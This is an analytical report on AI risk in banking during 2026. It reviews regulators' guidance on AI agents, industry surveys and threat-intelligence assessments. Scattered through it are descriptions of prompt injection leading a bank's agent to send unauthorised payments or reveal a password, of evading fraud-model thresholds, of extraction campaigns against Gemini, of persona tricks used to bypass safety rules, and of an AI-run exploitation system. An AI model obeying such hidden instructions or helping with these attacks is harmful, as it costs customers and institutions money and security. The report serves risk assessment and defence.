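In October 2026, three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank feared that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected, so they were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

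These concerns went well beyond prompt injection. Anand and colleagues mention two recent incidents, neither of which involved someone manipulating a bank's agent. The security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The South Korean case is an example of AI as a weapon. Better recovery plans would help a bank after such an intrusion, although they would do less for a customer whose assistant had sent one convincing but unauthorised payment.

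That kind of loss could also be hard to recognise. The bank's records would show an authorised agent using its normal permissions, and the agent's final message might not mention the payment. An investigator would need the document the agent had read to find the cause, along with a full record of its actions, which Brauchler advises institutions to keep.

American guidance on agents was still new. In April, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, had replaced their main guidance on model risk. The new guidance excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors published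 questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, to mean AI. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls should depend on how much harm an agent could do, not on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This fits the security tests, in which the model determined how often attacks worked and the agent's permissions determined what a successful attack could achieve.

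Examiners may ask what an agent can do, who can use it, which data it can reach and when a person has to step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that they may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface. Examiners may also distinguish between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who monitors the agent and can intervene. For a payment that takes seconds and is hard to reverse, only prior approval would reliably stop the money from leaving.

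None of this is binding, but *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely.

The framework also covers outside agents that deal with a bank through its ordinary channels, such as one that a customer has authorised to pay bills. The bank can't choose that agent's model or limit what it reads. If the agent follows a hidden instruction, the bank may receive a correctly authenticated order from the right account, with no sign that the customer didn't want the payment.

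## What surveys of financial institutions report

Surveys of financial institutions are better evidence of which AI systems firms use, and what worries them, than of how often anyone attacks those systems, because institutions can report only what they know. For example, a bank that carries out a hijacked AI agent's order may never record that anything went wrong.

*Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*, an early survey, was published in 2020, a year after FireEye's assessment. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The organisations came from many industries, including finance, and were too few to represent any one of them. But an organisation without such tools would probably have struggled to notice an attack, so a lack of reports from banks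 at the time was weak support for FireEye's low ratings.

### Deployment and human control

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to the industry, and 130 regulators and central banks between October 2025 and January 2026. The British foreign ministry supported the work. Among the financial firms, 74% were at least piloting AI for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. The fraud figure seems low given that banks have used AI to detect fraud for decades, possibly because more than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees and the sample included fund managers and insurers that may not check card payments for fraud.

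In the same survey, OpenAI's language models were the most widely used, by 76% of financial firms, followed by Google's at 57%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a bank's assistant runs on can use these figures to make a good guess at the provider, then test a prompt injection on one of that provider's models.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run their own survey. In 2024, the Bank of England found that 75% of firms used AI and another 10% planned to adopt it within three years. By 2026, 86% used it, close to the 85% those plans implied, so firms seem to have reported their plans fairly accurately. However, Whittaker (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that participation is voluntary, so the firms may differ from one survey to the next.

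Estimates of how many institutions use agents vary more. The table includes two further sources. *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) is by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud and AI security. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) is a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article about the latest British survey.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Share with AI agents |
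|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Financial firms worldwide, many of them small | October 2025 to January 2026 | 52%, including pilots |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 340 IT and security professionals worldwide | January to March 2026 | 62% |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | About 100 regulated British firms | Published October 2026 | 80% |

Agents spread quickly during this period, which may explain part of the rise, but the three surveys also questioned different people about different kinds of firm. The British figure of 80% may also cover only firms that use AI. If it covers all firms, and 86% of all firms used AI, then 93% of AI users had agents, which seems high. If it covers only AI users, about 69% of all firms had agents.

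The surveys differ even more on how much freedom agents have. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 38% of institutions with agents had given them "conditional or high autonomy", or about 24% of all respondents. In the British survey, 2% had given agents a high degree of autonomy. Much of the gap probably comes from the word "conditional", which could cover an agent that pays small bills within a fixed limit.

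Financial institutions still mostly keep AI agents out of trading. Fewer than a tenth of the British firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, and 凤凰网财经 reports that JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The experiments in which false headlines made language models sell shares are therefore more relevant to private investors' accounts than to these firms.

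The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of AI uses in the 2024 British survey made decisions with full autonomy. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than uses and covers only agents rather than all AI, so the match does not show that the level of autonomy stayed the same.

In 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the model made a range of decisions itself and left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. This gives limited protection against evasion, because an attacker can aim for a result that the model handles alone. Suppose that a fraud model approves payments scoring below 0.3, blocks those above 0.8 and sends the rest to an analyst. If a thief gets a fraudulent payment's score down to 0.25, the model approves it and no analyst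 sees it. Human review catches this kind of evasion only if someone also checks a sample of the cases about which the model was confident.

### What respondents meant by "adversarial AI"

The figure that 48% of respondents regard adversarial AI as a top risk comes from the Cambridge survey, where the option was worded "Adversarial & AI-driven cyber threats". That wording covers both attacks on a bank's own AI, such as poisoned credit data, and attacks that use AI, such as AI-written phishing. The share of respondents who regard attacks on their own AI as a top risk could therefore be anywhere from nearly zero to 48%.

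The report's executive summary shortens the option to "adversarial AI", which makes the misreading easy. Its discussion of the result is mostly about attackers' use of AI, including to find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. It also cites Anthropic's disclosures about the hacking ability of its Mythos model.

Other answers may also reflect some concern about attacks on models. For example, 47% chose "Data integrity & model drift". Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as customers' behaviour moves away from the training data. It can happen without an attack, but a risk manager who feared poisoning could reasonably have picked that option instead. And 44% chose market abuse and manipulation with the help of AI, which might include false news aimed at trading software.

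The 48% is also an average of three groups with different jobs:

| Group | Chose "Adversarial & AI-driven cyber threats" |
|---|---|
| Regulators | 57% |
| Financial firms | 50% |
| AI vendors | 35% |

Regulators consider the whole financial system, while a vendor may be thinking of its own product, which it has little reason to call vulnerable. Vendors' lower concern matters more if their customers don't check the products themselves. In the latest British survey, 81% of firms relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about the security of third-party AI, and only 24% reported understanding those systems in depth. The vendors in the Cambridge sample may not be the ones that supply British banks, so these findings are a reason for concern but don't prove a gap in any particular product.

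In all three groups, more respondents worried about data privacy and about unreliable answers than about adversarial threats. A bank can have privacy and reliability problems without any attacker. The ranking makes sense for a firm that sees a chatbot invent an answer every week and has never knowingly seen an attack on a model. But it reflects how prominent a problem is in respondents' work, which can differ a good deal from how much harm an attacker could do.

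### Reported incidents

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, which also asked about concerns, 20% of respondents reported known AI-related security incidents and another 21% were unsure whether they had had any. The survey ran from 15 January to 1 March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If all 340 respondents answered the question, about 68 knew of an incident.

"AI-related" is even broader than "adversarial". It covers an employee who pastes client records into a public chatbot as well as a criminal who hides instructions in a loan application. When asked about AI security risks, 61% of respondents named the leakage of sensitive data, far more than named prompt injection or attacks on models. This suggests that the first kind of incident was prominent in their minds, since the report explains that data can leak through ordinary use, such as prompts, saved chats and the document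 stores that assistants search.

The answers therefore put only loose limits on the number of attacks. The share of respondents who had had an incident would be 20% if none of the unsure respondents had had one, and 41% if all of them had. The share whose models had been attacked could be anywhere from zero to 41%, or higher if some of those who reported no incidents had missed one. The 340 respondents were also individuals, so several could work for the same large bank and report the same event.

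The security company Anjuna commissioned the survey, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026). Anjuna sells software that controls AI agents and keeps sensitive data from leaking, so the main finding suits its business. But the Cambridge survey, which had no such sponsor, also found that data privacy was the most common concern, at 73%.

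Many institutions would struggle to investigate a suspicious result from an AI model. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 45% named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle to better security. In the Cambridge survey, only half of the financial firms used any method for explaining their models' decisions, and the rest did not or were unsure. A firm that cannot tell why a model approved a loan will find it hard to tell whether the application was manipulated or the model misjudged an honest one.

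For *Modern Bank Heists 2026* (2026), the security company TrendAI surveyed 46 chief information security officers at financial institutions in June 2026. Of these, 41% said their organisation had suffered a destructive cyberattack in the past year, and 67% said intruders had worked against their defenders during an incident. Asked which threats concerned them most, 37% named the takeover of customers' accounts, 28% named email fraud against businesses, including schemes with deepfakes, and 26% named AI-written phishing.

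None of these figures measures attacks on an institution's models. Some account takeovers may involve a deepfake that fools a face check, but a thief can also take over an account with a stolen password. TrendAI mentions prompt injections hidden in images but doesn't give a number of cases. It also reports an 89% yearly rise in "AI-enabled attacks" without defining the term. The phrase normally means attacks made with AI, so the rise, whatever its true size, should be grouped with phishing and hacking, not attacks on models.

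One indirectly relevant result is that intruders had targeted confidential market information or investment strategies at 46% of the institutions. FireEye predicted that spies would take an interest in the applications firms use to prepare for deals, and this result shows that intruders want the same kind of information. A stolen strategy might include the trading model, which would give the thief white-box access. But the survey does not record whether anyone took or altered a model.

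The 41% who suffered destructive attacks are 19 of the 46 respondents. Even if TrendAI had chosen its respondents at random, the true share among all institutions could plausibly be as low as 28% or as high as 56%. It probably did not choose them at random, since security companies usually survey people they can reach, such as customers and contacts. TrendAI also sells several of the defences it recommends, including protection against prompt injection and deepfakes.

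### Counting attacks with a questionnaire

These surveys support the claim that AI is now common in finance, and that many firms depend on systems they don't fully understand. They don't establish how many models are under attack, and better wording would solve only part of that problem. A useful question would be whether, in the past twelve months, the institution had confirmed that somebody deliberately caused one of its models to give a wrong answer, excluding phishing, leaks and ordinary model errors. Institutions would also need to report which model was involved and how they look for such cases, because a bank that has never looked could report none even if its models had been attacked.

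Even banks that answered that question honestly would leave out attacks they had failed to recognise. Suppose that attackers manipulated a model at 10% of banks last year, and that one in five of those banks noticed. Only 2% of banks would then report an attack. A survey of 46 banks would have a 39% chance of finding no cases. A survey of 340 would find about seven, which would give a more precise estimate of the share of banks that noticed an attack, but the share attacked would still be five times higher.

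To correct for undetected attacks, analysts would need to know what share of attacks banks detect. Banks could estimate this share by having their own testers send manipulated payments or applications through the live system and counting how many the staff notice. If staff noticed one in five, analysts could multiply the reported cases by five for a rough estimate of the total. Real attackers may be easier or harder to spot than testers, so the result would be uncertain. None of the published survey figures includes such a correction.

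## Threat-intelligence and official assessments since 2019

Survey respondents can report only the attacks they have noticed. Intelligence agencies and security companies watch attackers as well as victims, so they might know of attacks on financial models that banks have missed. The US Treasury, Britain's NCSC, FS-ISAC and Google have all published assessments since FireEye issued its five ratings in 2019. These assessments mostly concern how attackers will use AI to break into computers or deceive people. None of those in the table below estimates the probability that someone will make a bank's model give a wrong answer.

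### Four organisations and their evidence

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews from late 2023 with financial firms, technology companies, data providers and anti-fraud companies. The Treasury cautioned that the findings reflect participants' perceptions and are not an authoritative account of how firms use AI.

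The NCSC based its May 2025 assessment on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It was the only one of the four organisations to use the British probability yardstick. The assessment covers AI in cyber intrusion but not influence operations, so it does not consider false news aimed at trading software.

Google's analysts, who took over FireEye's intelligence work, publish a regular report on attackers and AI, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The February 2026 edition covers late 2025 and relies heavily on Google's observations of how people used its Gemini models. The May 2026 edition also draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated.

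FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026), dated 19 April, is a few pages of advice to financial firms. It is based on announcements of what the newest AI models could do and cites no incidents.

| Assessment | Judgement and exact wording | AI as target or weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, March 2024 | Attackers with new AI tools are "likely" to have the advantage at first | Weapon |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Growing use of AI "almost certainly" enlarges the attack surface | Target |
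| NCSC, May 2025 | AI-enabled tools will "highly likely" give more groups the ability to break into systems | Weapon |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, advanced attacks are "unlikely" to 2027 | Weapon |
| Google, February 2026 | Analysts "have not observed" direct attacks by state-linked groups on the most advanced models | Target |
| FS-ISAC, April 2026 | Firms have an "unknown window" before attackers get the new capabilities | Weapon |
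| Google, May 2026 | Analysts have "high confidence" that criminals used AI to find and exploit a software flaw | Weapon |

The last row gives analytic confidence, not probability. Google was describing something that it believed had already happened.

### What bankers told the Treasury

Most of the financial firms' representatives told the Treasury that some attackers might have experimented with AI-related attacks, but that the successful attacks had mainly involved deceiving people or faking identities. Their account matches the recorded crimes, but it is weaker evidence that nobody was attacking other models, because only a few of the firms had begun to study weaknesses specific to AI.

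The Treasury wrote that effective attacks on AI systems were "expanding", but gave no count. It listed poisoning, evasion, model extraction and the leakage of confidential data through a model's answers, but did not say which was most likely. Its definition of evasion is misleading because it describes attackers who "corrupt a model" by giving it a chosen input, whereas evasion leaves the model unchanged. A security team that took the definition literally might compare the model with a clean copy, find no difference and wrongly rule out an attack.

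The Treasury was more worried about insiders than FireEye had been. It pointed out that insiders are more likely to have direct access to AI systems and can harm the systems more easily.

Based on its interviews, the Treasury also expected fraud blocked by large institutions to move to smaller ones. Firms share little data on fraud, so a large bank can train a good model on its own records while a small one cannot. One large firm estimated that training on its own data had halved its fraud. The Treasury was writing about ordinary fraud, but an attacker who wanted to fool a model would have a similar reason to start with a small bank. Pooling fraud data, which most of the interviewed institutions wanted, would help small banks catch up, but it would also put records from many banks in one place, where a thief could steal them to train a surrogate model or a dishonest participant could poison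 them.

### What the NCSC meant by an attack surface

The NCSC's strongest judgement about AI as a target is that the growing use of AI "almost certainly presents an increased attack surface", particularly in critical national infrastructure, which in Britain includes finance. It added that threat actors would "almost certainly" exploit this. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%.

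The NCSC could be so sure partly because little has to happen for its judgements to be true. Almost any new system gives attackers another way in to try, and one successful prompt injection anywhere would confirm that they had exploited it. The NCSC did not estimate how often such attacks would succeed or how much harm they would do.

The NCSC assessment lists direct and indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks (which compromise a supplier in order to reach its customers) as ways to exploit an AI system and get into the wider systems around it. For example, a bank's assistant could obey a hidden instruction and disclose a password. The list does not cover a loan applicant who adjusts the answers on a form until the credit model approves a bad loan, because the applicant gains money without getting into any system. The assessment uses the word "evasion"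 to mean hiding from a network's defenders, not making a trained model misjudge an input.

The NCSC's judgement on wider access is closer to FireEye's forecast that criminals would find it easier to obtain attack methods. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools "as a service", which would help novices, who start with little capability. However, these tools are for breaking into computers, and renting one does not give a criminal a way to make a bank's model classify a fraudulent payment as normal.

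### The first fully automated attack

In the same assessment, the NCSC called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027 and wrote that skilled people would need to stay involved. Eighteen months later, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. It monitors widely used software and compares the code before and after each security fix to infer what the flaw was. It then writes a program to exploit the flaw and runs it against organisations that may not have installed the fix. Data on the hackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites, and Otto mentions no banks among the targets.

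Whether this contradicts the NCSC depends on what it meant by "advanced", which it did not define. The system exploited flaws that software makers had already fixed, and it left obvious traces. Getting into a well-defended bank unnoticed would be harder. The NCSC's statement that skilled people would have to stay involved has held up less well, since Google found no human involvement at any stage.

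Even if the attack counts as advanced, a single event cannot refute a forecast of 25% to 35%. Suppose that one forecaster is accurate, so that things he calls "unlikely" happen 30% of the time, and that another is too complacent, so that they happen 60% of the time. A reader doesn't know which of the two made a forecast and thinks each equally probable. If the "unlikely" event then happens, the chance that the complacent one made it rises to

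0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%

That is weak evidence of complacency. A fair test of the NCSC would need dozens of its judgements, including those about events that never happened. The NCSC also warned in the same document that technical surprise was "likely".

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting intrusions that used agent software originally designed for security testing. The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. However, AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends its projections to 2028.

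### Copying models, and attacking the software around them

Among the assessments, Google's February edition has the most direct observations of attacks on AI models. During 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most advanced ones, by the state-linked groups it tracks. But it often caught private companies and researchers around the world trying to extract its own models.

Google calls the method distillation. Developers often use it legitimately, and Google sells a service for it, but using it on Gemini without permission breaks the terms of use. In one campaign, Google counted more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts instructed it to reason in the user's language, apparently to make it reveal the full text. Google thinks the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says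 its systems detected the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

Google gave one financial example, a hypothetical case in which a competitor copies a model tuned for financial data analysis to make a rival product. The company selling the original model would lose business, but its customers would still get correct answers. A fraudster who copied a lender's model would instead aim to find applications that the lender would wrongly approve.

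A competitor would also leave very different traces from a fraudster, because a competitor needs a copy that performs well on every kind of question, while a fraudster can use a rough one. If a lender's eligibility checker allowed each visitor five quotes a day, asking 100,000 questions in a day would take 20,000 visitors. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which 200 fake visitors could make in a day. The NIST figure comes mostly from research on other kinds of model, but it suggests that a lender should not wait for traffic on the scale that Google saw.

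It is unclear what Google counts as a "direct attack". In the same edition, it reported that APT31, a Chinese state-linked group, had posed as a security researcher to get Gemini's help in planning tests against particular American targets. The May edition describes such false personas as a simple form of prompt injection. NIST's taxonomy includes bypassing an owner's restrictions among the goals of attacks on generative AI, so by that standard state-linked groups had attacked Gemini. Google presumably meant attempts to steal, damage or alter a model, and its report of "no direct attacks" does not mean that these groups had not tried to manipulate one.

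By May, Google's reporting had a separate section on AI as a target, mostly about the software around the models. Google judged frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" but found that attackers were going after the components that connect them to data and tools. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their applications to language models from different suppliers. The group planted a program that stole passwords and access keys, then made money from them by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

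A bank that had installed the compromised version of LiteLLM could have lost the keys to its cloud accounts even if its AI models had worked correctly. Tim Sloane, the payments analyst who answered FireEye's claims, had expected criminals to break into a supplier and send its customers a sabotaged model. TeamPCP did something similar with a connector instead of a model, which suggests that he was right to expect attacks through suppliers. Google warned that intruders with this kind of access could also use a company's own AI to find and extract sensitive information, but it did not report that anyone had.

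The May edition ends with a list of 12 techniques that Google's analysts had observed, sorted by the categories of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Only two are clearly attacks on an AI system: compromising AI software and bypassing a language model's safety rules. The others mostly describe how attackers obtain or use AI, for instance by registering accounts in bulk or cloning a voice. The list does not include poisoning training data or evading a model that scores payments, loans or trades.

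### The turn to software flaws

In 2026, official warnings focused on AI that finds flaws in ordinary software. The shift began in April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is good at finding them. By 19 April, FS-ISAC was telling financial firms that traditional assumptions about managing software flaws "no longer hold".

Companies used to rank security flaws by how difficult they were to exploit and could leave the least urgent for months. FS-ISAC argued that attackers no longer need to choose between flaws, because AI can turn even minor ones into working attacks. FS-ISAC advised firms to assume that attackers are about to exploit every known flaw, to fix internet-facing systems first, and to measure repair times in days instead of weeks.

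One of its recommendations does concern a bank's own AI. FS-ISAC suggested a "controlled delay" before firms adopt new open-source software or models, to give them time to find problems. This is hard to combine with its advice to update quickly. Installing every new version of LiteLLM at once might have given a firm TeamPCP's password-stealing program, but delaying a security fix leaves it exposed to systems such as exploit_agent. A bank would have to separate urgent fixes from other updates, and suppliers' announcements don't always make clear which are urgent.

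In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not fixed and may not know about. This one let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks finding it early may have stopped them.

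In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) followed with a warning that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). NCSC New Zealand, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, likewise presents the discovery of software vulnerabilities as the main security concern about the newest models and expects attackers to exploit these flaws faster and on a larger scale.

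On 3 November, the head of Britain's NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He cited the number of flaws that software makers were fixing, including more than a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Martin adds that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Google's figures seem to conflict with that. Otto reports that the company counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. But August may have been an unusual month, and 22 is still small compared with a thousand fixes. The count also leaves out attacks on flaws that makers have already fixed, which are the kind exploit_agent carries out. Counting published exploits, however, can badly overstate the danger. After two fixes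 to the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

This affects financial models indirectly, because an intruder can copy a model or alter its training data. FireEye rated poisoning of trade simulators a low risk partly because an attacker would need inside knowledge, and poisoning a deal model would usually require a break-in. If AI makes break-ins easier, those obstacles shrink, though intruders will still have simpler ways to make money. None of these warnings describes an intruder who tampered with a bank's model.

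### Judged unlikely, or never assessed

None of these organisations judged attacks on fraud and credit models to be unlikely, though a security manager who read all of their documents might infer it. The Treasury described the attacks without estimating their likelihood. The NCSC considered AI systems as a way into a network. FS-ISAC's 2026 advisory is about software flaws, although its 2024 taxonomy had listed poisoning and model theft. Google looked for attacks on its own models, so its findings are weak evidence about attacks on a model running inside a bank.

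Financial regulators had different priorities. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from system outages. Those plans are not meant for a manipulated credit model, which keeps running but approves the wrong applicants.

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, comes closest to a general forecast of attackers' behaviour. It judges that AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change their goals and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This does not settle whether attackers will target financial institutions' AI systems, because a card thief could switch from stealing passwords to fooling a fraud model and still have the same goal of getting money.

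FireEye is therefore the only one of these organisations to have rated attacks on particular financial AI systems. Its successor at Google has better information about attackers' use of AI than FireEye had in 2019, but the February and May editions of its report do not update FireEye's five ratings. The analysts may have judged that other threats matter more, or they may be limited by what they can observe.

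### Blind spots

Google can observe how people use Gemini, and Mandiant investigates the networks of clients that call it after a break-in, but neither company sees much of the decisions a bank's models make. When a fraud model wrongly approves a payment, Mandiant has no network intrusion to investigate.

An invented figure shows how much silence is worth in that position. Suppose that Google would hear about 2% of successful attacks on banks' models. If there were ten such attacks in a year, the chance that it heard of none would be

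(1 − 0.02)¹⁰ = 82%

If there were 100 attacks, the chance that a report would mention none would be 13%, and with 300 it would be about 0.2%. At the assumed detection rate, a report that mentions no attacks is therefore reasonable evidence against hundreds of them but almost none against ten. The real detection rate is unknown and probably differs by type of attack. Investigators would be more likely to learn about a poisoned database, which usually requires a break-in, than about a well-chosen payment amount.

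Government agencies may see more because they have classified sources, but those sources are best suited to following states and organised hacking groups. An intelligence agency is unlikely to notice a person who submits a slightly false loan application.

The Treasury asked institutions directly, which avoids some of this, but the answers depend on whether the institutions know what to look for. Participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. They also complained that suppliers' descriptions of products didn't match how the products worked, which would make it harder to tell whether a failure involved AI.

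### Commercial interests

Google sells protection against the threats it reports, so frightening reports are good for its sales. On the day it announced the automated attack, Google used the finding in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) to promote Google AI Threat Defense, a product built on Gemini.

But Google also sells Gemini, so it has the opposite interest when AI is the target. Its statement that frontier models are "highly resilient to direct compromise" reassures potential customers, including banks. The public prompt-injection competitions are a useful check on that claim, since participants repeatedly got agents built on leading models to break their rules. Google could reply that an agent can obey a hidden instruction without its underlying model being compromised, but a bank could lose money either way.

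Neither interest shows that the findings are false. Google gave technical reasons for its claim about the first AI-built zero-day, such as the invented severity score, and other specialists can assess those reasons. Commercial interest is more likely to affect the choice of subject, because a security company gains little from studying an attack for which it has neither data nor a product.

The NCSC and FS-ISAC don't sell security software, but they want organisations to act. Both use their warnings about AI to press for measures they have long recommended, such as fixing flaws promptly and replacing old systems. That advice is sound, but promoting it gives them little reason to dwell on attacks that prompt repairs would not stop, such as a payment chosen to score just below a bank's threshold.

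### Forecasts that events cannot settle

Vague wording makes several of the 2026 forecasts impossible to test. In February, Google (2026) wrote that other businesses with AI models "will likely face" model extraction "in the near future". It did not say how soon or how many businesses, so the forecast would fit either one credible case next month or widespread extraction five years from now. FS-ISAC's "unknown window" makes the uncertainty explicit, but it has no end date that could prove it wrong. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, states that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A bank cannot tell from that how much its risk has risen.

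Other statements are too broad to be useful measures of the threat. In September, researchers at Google said that people could assume all threat actors use AI "in some capacity", and Woollacott (2026) used the remark for the headline *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. That description covers both a fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email and the operators of exploit_agent. If nearly every attacker already counts, the measure cannot rise much further, even if attackers become more dangerous.

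Adding a date to a forecast helps, but readers also need to know what counts as an attack. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), Horne said in November that Britain was likely to face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. If he was using "likely" as the yardstick defines it, he meant a 55% to 75% chance. But one reader might count an AI-written phishing email to a power company, which would make the forecast almost certain to come true, while another might count only an attack that cut off the power.

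A testable forecast about financial models would need a probability, a date, a defined event and someone to judge whether it happened. For instance, an agency could estimate the chance that, before the end of 2028, a court or regulator will confirm that someone deliberately caused a British bank's credit or payment-fraud model to approve at least £1 million in loans or payments it should have refused. The forecast would exclude cases that relied only on a false identity. It would also not cover undetected attacks, so the agency could publish a second estimate for those, with lower confidence, and explain how it expected them to come to light.
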